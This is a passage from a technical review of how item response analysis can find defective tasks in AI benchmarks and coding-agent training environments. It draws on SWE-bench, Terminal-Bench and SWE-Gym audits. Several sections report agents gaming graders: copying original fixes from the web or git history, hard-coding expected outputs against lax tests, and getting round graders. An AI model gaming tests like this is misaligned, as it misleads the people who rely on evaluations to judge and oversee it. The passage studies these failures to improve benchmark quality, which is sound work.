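Adding more models from the same developers soon helps little. With ρ = 0.5, any number of models from one developer counts as at most two independent models, so the 12 developers together count as at most 24. One model from a thirteenth developer counts as one more. This is a good reason to follow Truong and colleagues' recommendation to include models from at least ten organizations.

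Their experiment supports the claim less well than the argument does. They drew between 1 and 18 organizations at random and used all the models from each, and precision rose with the number of organizations. But they had 90 models in total, an average of five per organization, so a panel from two organizations had about ten models and a panel from ten had about 50. The improvement could have come from the number of models alone. The same problem affects their results on size and release date, where raising the cutoff let in more models as well as larger or newer ones. A cleaner test would fix the panel at, say, 30 models and draw them from 5, 10 or 15 organizations.

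This form of the design effect applies to an average. A shared error distorts a slope mainly when the related models are also similar in ability. If a family's models share a strange habit and all sit near the top of the scale, the habit lowers one end of the curve. If they are spread from the bottom to the top, it lowers the whole curve and leaves the slope mostly unchanged. For a slope, the denominator is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρρ_θ, where ρ_θ is the correlation between the abilities of models in the same family. With ρ_θ = 0.4, the panel of 60 is equivalent to 33 independent models instead of 20. Five sizes of one model are therefore more useful to an audit than five fine-tuned versions of its largest size. In coding benchmarks, runs of one model with different scaffolds (the software through which an agent works) raise the same problem.

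No published figure for ρ in these panels can be used directly. The two most similar models in Land and Bikel's panel have a correlation of 0.78, but that can't serve as ρ, because unrelated models also agree on which items are easy. Suppose two models each pass the easy half of a test 95% of the time and the hard half 5% of the time. Even if their results are otherwise independent, they have a correlation of 0.81, so a cutoff of 0.8 would remove one of the models. A better measure is to subtract each model's predicted chance of passing each item from its actual result and correlate the differences. Land and Bikel accept that their effective number of models is below 114 and that their precision figures are less certain than the fit implies, but they don't estimate by how much.

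Using MMLU data, Takayama and Shimizu plotted each model's estimated ability in high-school government and politics against the average probability it gave to correct answers. The points formed several bands rather than one curve, and the upper band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral, an open model that many developers have fine-tuned. Models with the same average could have different estimated abilities, depending on which items they did well on, and the models derived from Mistral tended to do well on the same items, so the 6,544 entries in the data are far from independent.

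### Repeated attempts and answer probabilities

A team that can't get more models can collect more information from each one. The simplest way is to have every model attempt each item several times and use its pass rate instead of a single pass or fail. This reduces the effect of chance, but the model's peculiarities still affect the results.

The benefit of averaging several attempts per model depends on how much of the variation in results is luck. On an item that half of all attempts pass, single results have a variance of 0.25. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from real differences between the models' chances of passing and 0.15 from luck. Averaging five attempts cuts the variance from luck to 0.03, so the total falls to 0.13. The covariance with the rest of the test stays the same, so a correlation of 0.3 rises to 0.42. In the example with 1,000 items, this raises precision with 30 models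 from 48% to 83%, almost as high as with 60 models and one attempt each.

Repeated attempts help little if each model gives nearly the same answer every time, because there is little luck to average out. With 0.20 of the variance from differences between models and 0.05 from luck, five attempts raise precision only to 57%. They also require 150 runs of the benchmark, compared with 60 for the larger panel, so adding new models is the better choice as long as suitable ones exist. Repeated attempts by one model also can't show whether other models in its family tend to give the same wrong answer.

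On multiple-choice questions, an analyst can sometimes skip the repeated attempts and use the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. Two models that assign it 0.55 and 0.95 both pass, but the second is much more confident. Takayama and Shimizu combined such probabilities with passes and fails in one two-parameter model. They assumed that both types of result have the same expected value at a given ability, and they fitted the curves with a method that accepts any number between 0 and 1 as a response.

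The simulations used 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 models, each measured five times. From 100 models upwards, the error in the item parameters shrank in proportion to 1/√n for both pass/fail responses and probabilities, so halving it takes four times as many models. The error started lower with probabilities. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with pass/fail responses reduced the error slightly more than adding another 100 models with pass/fail responses.

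In Takayama and Shimizu's simulation, adding a few models with passes and fails to 100 models with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the procedure gave the noisy results as much weight as the precise ones. It is also uncertain how much probabilities help in practice, because Takayama and Shimizu chose how much the simulated probabilities fluctuated rather than taking that amount from real models. The simulation also leaves out differences between real models in how their confidence relates to their accuracy.

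Takayama and Shimizu had MMLU results for 22 models in two forms, passes and fails from one leaderboard and probabilities from another. Ability estimates tended to be higher when based on passes and fails than when based on probabilities. When they turned each set of probabilities into a single answer by taking the most probable option, the resulting accuracy came much closer to that of the other leaderboard, so most of the gap seems to come from the type of result. An auditor who has probabilities for weak open models and only passes and fails for strong closed ones would overestimate the difference in ability between the two groups.

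Auditors most need this method for the strongest models, but it is unavailable for many of them. Some companies do not release answer probabilities for their models, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no simple probability for each option at the start. In these cases, the auditor has to rely on pass/fail results, with repeated runs if the budget allows.

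## Coding-agent tasks and reinforcement learning environments

Coding benchmarks look well suited to an item response audit, because programs do the grading and some organizers publish every run's result on every task. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on an issue from a Python project. An agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code, writes a patch, and passes if hidden tests succeed on the patched code. Some tests check the fix, and others check that the patch breaks nothing else. The tests of the fix come from the code change that originally resolved the issue, so their author had one particular solution in mind.

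### A model and its scaffold

The test taker here is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that provides the model's tools and prompts and controls how often it can retry. Bulut had 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified after dropping two with corrupt result files. The 473 tasks that at least one run solved had a median discrimination of 2.3. At that value, a run has a 9% chance of solving a task if its ability is one standard deviation below the task's difficulty, and a 91% chance if it is one standard deviation above. The curves are this steep partly because the runs vary so widely in ability, solving between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks. Bulut doesn't report how many tasks had a negative discrimination.

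Other fits to coding benchmarks had different aims. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, limited discrimination to values between 0.1 and 4, so their curves can't show success falling as ability rises. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, estimated a "feasibility ceiling" for every task. An auditor would want to know this ceiling, but they used it to choose small sets of informative tasks. Their panels had 70 models for SWE-bench Verified but only 14 for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

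Bulut also split the variance in ability into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the specific pairing of the two. Across all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53%, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing for 9%. The scaffold's share is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data can't separate a good model from a good scaffold. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. They were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, at 88%, 8% and 4%. The analysis leaves out the two corrupt files, which would have distorted it by raising the variance due to the pairing from 0.29 to 1.67.

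Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had already modeled an agent's ability as a simple sum:

P(pass) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b).

On SWE-bench Verified, adding model and scaffold abilities predicted the results of new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds with an AUC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for each task's average solve rate. Bulut's statistical tests reject strict additivity, but the departure is small. The sum puts runs from several leaderboards on one scale, so an auditor can use abilities estimated elsewhere when a benchmark has few runs. It can't flag defects by itself, because every task has the same discrimination and a task that strong agents fail is just assigned a high difficulty, b. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits a similar model, notes that difficulty estimates may also reflect how strict the tests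 are.

Agents' results also vary between attempts. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), one agent solved 72 tasks with each of three random seeds, but the sets of solved tasks differed by 15 to 24 tasks between any two seeds. Results can differ more between submissions labelled with the same model and scaffold. Liu and colleagues found three such submissions, made on different dates, that solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

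Terminal-Bench 2.0 calls for five attempts per task, and Ge and colleagues count a task as passed if at least half succeed. An audit should keep the number of successful attempts, because this majority rule lowers pass rates that are already below 50%. If overly strict tests limit strong agents to a 40% chance of passing on each attempt, the rule records a pass only 32% of the time, and a weak agent's 20% becomes 6%. The strong agents' pass rate then looks lower than it is, and the task looks more like one that no agent passes.

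### What direct audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue doesn't specify. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix with a different function name crashes on import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the issue doesn't describe. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

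OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to those tasks. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, before counting any defects in the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Bulut's data include only 27 tasks that no run solved, so at least 55 of the flawed tasks have at least one pass. Their slopes can therefore be estimated, and too-strict tests don't always make every run fail.

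OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports a different procedure for SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The filter's precision was therefore between 70% and 87%, about the same as that of the item response flags in Land and Bikel's audit, though the filter used far more information than passes and fails. Neither count includes defects among the 445 unflagged tasks.

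Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, then repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). This figure is higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes 223 tasks in which Scale AI changed only the grading files, often to stop a script from running tests unrelated to the task. Many of those tasks probably already graded most patches correctly. The paper's defect categories let us predict how each defect would appear in a response matrix. The table omits 21 miscellaneous cases.

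| Defect | Tasks repaired or discarded | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading script or environment | 247 | Flatter slope and lower ceiling, occasionally a negative slope |
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | Low ceiling or no slope, but a positive slope if strong models know the original fix |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Raised floor, usually with a positive slope |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 22 | Ordinary easy item |
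| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | No slope or a negative slope |

A contradiction between the instruction and the test is the closest equivalent of a wrong answer key. In one task, the instruction told agents to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two of the four agents tried did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expects "Sample". (Dan and colleagues class this task under unstated requirements, because the instruction never mentions removing the suffix.) If stronger models follow instructions more exactly, they will fail such a test more often. But a weak agent passes only if its mistake happens to produce what the test expects, and most mistakes don't. As with free answers in mathematics, the most likely result is that every agent fails, which leaves a column of zeros in the data.

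Faulty grading scripts can also penalize careful work. In 44 runs, agents edited stored test data, which prevented the hidden tests from being installed. In another case, an agent used git to set its changes aside and then restore them. This left outdated compiled files behind, so the grader tested the old code. Agents that run comparisons and write their own tests are more likely to trigger such faults, and they may also be the stronger agents. This is one of the few ways a coding task with a correct instruction and correct tests could get a negative slope.

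Tests that check too little are harder to find from the matrix because, as the theory predicts, they mostly make a task look easier than it is. In a task to add a cache, for example, the tests cover only the error cases, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 19.78% of them.

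Replacing the tests with a judging model would not solve this. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three judging models' verdicts with the test results of 35 agents on 250 tasks. Among failed patches for the same task, the judges accepted those from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the worse half. Zhou and colleagues saw the same leniency towards strong models in mathematics, where it makes curves steeper. Some of the accepted patches may have been correct, though, because the comparison counts every patch that fails the tests as wrong, and some tests are too strict.

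### Fixes that agents remember or look up

An agent that can reproduce the original fix can pass a test that would reject an independent solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning mentions that the Django web framework may have added this parameter around version 4.1. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue text for some tasks.

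This kind of memory reverses the expected pattern. Suppose weak agents write a correct patch 30% of the time and strong agents 90% of the time. The tests reject 95% of correct patches from weak agents, which have to guess the right name, but only 60% from strong agents, which often remember it. The pass rates are then 1.5% and 36%, so the task looks hard and discriminates well, even though its tests reject most correct patches from both groups.

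Agents with internet access can look up a fix they don't remember. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), published by the coding-tool company Cursor, audited SWE-bench Pro runs. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max without knowing which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. It mostly found the original code change on the public web, and sometimes it searched the project's stored history for the commit that fixed the bug.

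Jain then removed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If 63% of successes involved retrieval, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

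Retrieval was most common among newer and more capable models, which is a problem for an audit. A grader that accepts a copied fix gives these models extra passes, which steepens the task's curve. The copied patch also contains whatever names and messages an overly strict test requires, so retrieval can hide that second defect. During their repairs, Dan and colleagues also found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

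An auditor could run the same agents with and without network access and compare the two response matrices. A task that many strong agents pass only with access deserves review. It may be too hard for them otherwise, or its tests may require something that only the original fix contains.

### Tasks that no agent solves

Unanimous failure was strong evidence of a wrong answer key in Land and Bikel's data, but it is weaker evidence of a defect in agent tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski et al., 2026) examined 125 tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had passed honestly. For each task, it checked whether the task author's solution passed, whether the environment worked, and whether agents could get around the grader.

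| Result of the check | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Author's solution passes and no disqualifying fault found | 78 |
| Not enough evidence that anyone can solve it | 21 |
| Author's solution fails | 14 |
| At least half of the failures come from infrastructure | 8 |
| Passable only by getting round the grader | 4 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) therefore have an identified fault. The true share may be much higher, because a passing run of the author's solution shows only that the tests accept one way of solving the task. The `get_annotation` task would also pass this check. For 53 of the 78 apparently sound tasks, the record contains only one run of the author's solution.

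Liu and colleagues use human estimates of effort to argue that shared failures on SWE-bench Verified are not simply the result of defects. Ten leading agents all failed 51 of its tasks, and annotators had estimated that a third of these would take more than an hour. All ten agents solved 285 tasks, and annotators had estimated that 49% of these would take under 15 minutes. The unsolved tasks therefore tend to be harder, but a task that takes an hour can also have tests that require an unstated function name. OpenAI's audit suggests that tasks are often both hard and defective in this way.

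No published study appears to have ranked coding tasks by discrimination, or by Land and Bikel's comparison of curves, and then checked the ranking against an expert review. SWE-bench Verified could support such a study, since it has 166 usable runs and OpenAI's expert review of 138 tasks. A fair test would also need a review of some tasks that o3 solved reliably. Otherwise, all the known defects would be in hard tasks, and a simple count of failures would seem better at finding defects than it is.

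### Pass rates in a training set

The nearest comparison is an audit of SWE-Gym, a training set of tasks in the same format as SWE-bench, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* Two language models compared every check in each task's hidden tests with the issue text. When either model flagged a check as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if an alternative failed the tests and the model that wrote it rated it reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were flawed. Two of the researchers, who did not know the verdicts, agreed that 33 of 45 suspected checks required something that neither the issue nor the code determines, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

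Zhang and colleagues also had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, the model never solved 77, and 57 of those (74%) had overly strict tests. The share was 20% among tasks it solved at least once and 28% in the whole sample. The auditing models had not seen these results. A reviewer who checked only the never-solved tasks would find 57 of the 142 tasks with overly strict tests. However, Zhang and colleagues had deliberately limited never-solved tasks to 15% of this sample. They made up 54% of the pool it was drawn from, so the same rule would flag more than half of the tasks there.

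The pass rate was a poor indicator of lax tests. At least 26% of the 1,854 different patches that passed were wrong, and the share was between 19% and 36% at every pass rate.

These differences matter because GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. Most developers' pass-rate filters remove these tasks. The flawed tasks with mixed results stay in, and they supplied a fifth of the groups from which the model learned anything. In one such task, the issue asks for a warning that a feature will be removed but doesn't give the warning's wording, while the test requires the original sentence. In one group of attempts at this task, every patch added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced the original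 sentence.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks and tested it on tasks from other projects. The table shows the percentage solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
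| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

The audited tasks gave the best results on both benchmarks, while replacing the never-solved tasks gave no consistent gain. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each set had three runs, with standard deviations of one to three points.

Discrimination could add information beyond the pass rate for the 85 flawed tasks with mixed results. It would reveal the flaws if stronger models did no better on these tasks than weaker ones, but not if stronger models remembered the original wording more often. Zhang and colleagues had pass counts from only one model, so they could not estimate discrimination.

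### Checkpoints are not a panel

The dozens of checkpoints that a developer saves while training a model make a weak panel, because they share nearly all their weights and behave very similarly. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, six tasks changed result between two checkpoints 15 training steps apart, while 15 to 24 differed between random seeds. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.95, the usual correction for related test takers makes 20 checkpoints equivalent to about one independent model.

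Training can also change what the total score measures. Suppose most of an environment's tests are lax and the model learns to hard-code expected outputs. Its pass rate rises on the tasks with lax tests and falls on the few with thorough tests. If an audit treats later checkpoints as more able because they earn more reward, the thorough tests get negative slopes, and the audit flags them as defective even though they are the only sound graders.

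Checkpoints are more useful for separating hard tasks from impossible ones. Zhang and colleagues compared tasks that the base model never solved. During training, those with too-strict tests had an average reward of 0.8%, while those that had survived the audit reached 7.6%. A task that stays at zero while similar tasks improve is a better candidate for review than one that only starts at zero.

Some training systems already run a form of item response model on these data. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, describe the chance of solving mathematics problem *i* at training step *t* as

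P(pass) = σ(zᵢᵀθₜ − bᵢ).

Here θₜ is a list of 32 abilities that change quickly, bᵢ is a difficulty that hardly changes, and zᵢ is a list of weights for how much each ability matters for the problem. The system computes zᵢ from the problem's text before training, so it cannot use the results to detect a falling curve. It uses the predictions to choose problems on which a group of attempts is likely to have mixed results. For eight attempts, the probability of mixed results is 99% when the chance of passing is one half and 34% when it is 5%. A scheduler like this will mostly skip problems whose graders reject everything, but it will favor a problem whose grader gives random verdicts, because the results stay mixed.

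### Partial rewards

Many environments return a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests passed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports the share of tasks with a perfect score, the share with at least 0.95, and the average score. The choice of threshold matters if an auditor turns these scores into passes and fails. If one of a task's 20 equally weighted tests wrongly rejects a correct solution, that solution scores 0.95. It fails if a pass requires a perfect score but passes if the threshold is 0.95. The error lowers the average score only slightly.

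Ge and colleagues note that their model covers only passes and fails, and they suggest extending it with older item response models for graded scores. Hardy and colleagues' isotonic statistic accepts partial scores directly. An alternative is to treat each test as its own item. The broken test would then stand out, because agents that pass the other 19 all fail it. Zhang and colleagues similarly removed suspect checks from 20 flawed tasks and regraded the failed attempts, 30% of which then passed. Treating tests separately can't identify the faulty one when a crash makes them all fail at once, as happens when the missing `get_annotation` function stops the whole test file from loading.

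### Screening a new environment

A new environment has no leaderboard, so its developer would have to build a panel of models from scratch. Ge and colleagues cite an average cost of $350 to $500 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, or $0.70 to $1.00 per attempt. At that price, one attempt by each of 60 models at the 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym would cost $95,000 to $136,000. Reading the tasks may be a better use of the money. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, a single reading without running any code matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT.

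Even a varied panel of models won't expose a lax grader if it accepts wrong answers from all of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that three unrelated models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any training, and that the faulty tests accepted them. Attempts collected during training exposed 74 faulty tasks that a check made before training had classified as clean.

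Developers' published procedures rely on such direct checks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sequence of rubric checks, deliberate attacks on the grader, attempts to confirm that models can solve each task, and trial training runs. Faults found late lead to repairs and a new round of checks. Developers could use the attempts from the solvability stage to compare strong and weak models' results, if several different models made them.

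The closest thing to an item response screen for agent tasks is in benchmark construction, where *Embodied-BenchForge* sends items that look reversed for review of their answer, scoring or wording. Discrimination estimates can be very uncertain on agent tasks. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, only seven of 84 tasks had discrimination clearly above the median, and the highest estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 22.9.

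No published work appears to have flagged tasks in a training environment by their discrimination and then reviewed them, so the precision of such flags is unmeasured. The 81% to 95% precision in Land and Bikel's audit is a poor estimate of it. Most of their items were choices between two responses, where a wrong key reverses the item's curve so that stronger models score lower, whereas a program that fails a wrong test usually just scores zero, like any other failed attempt.
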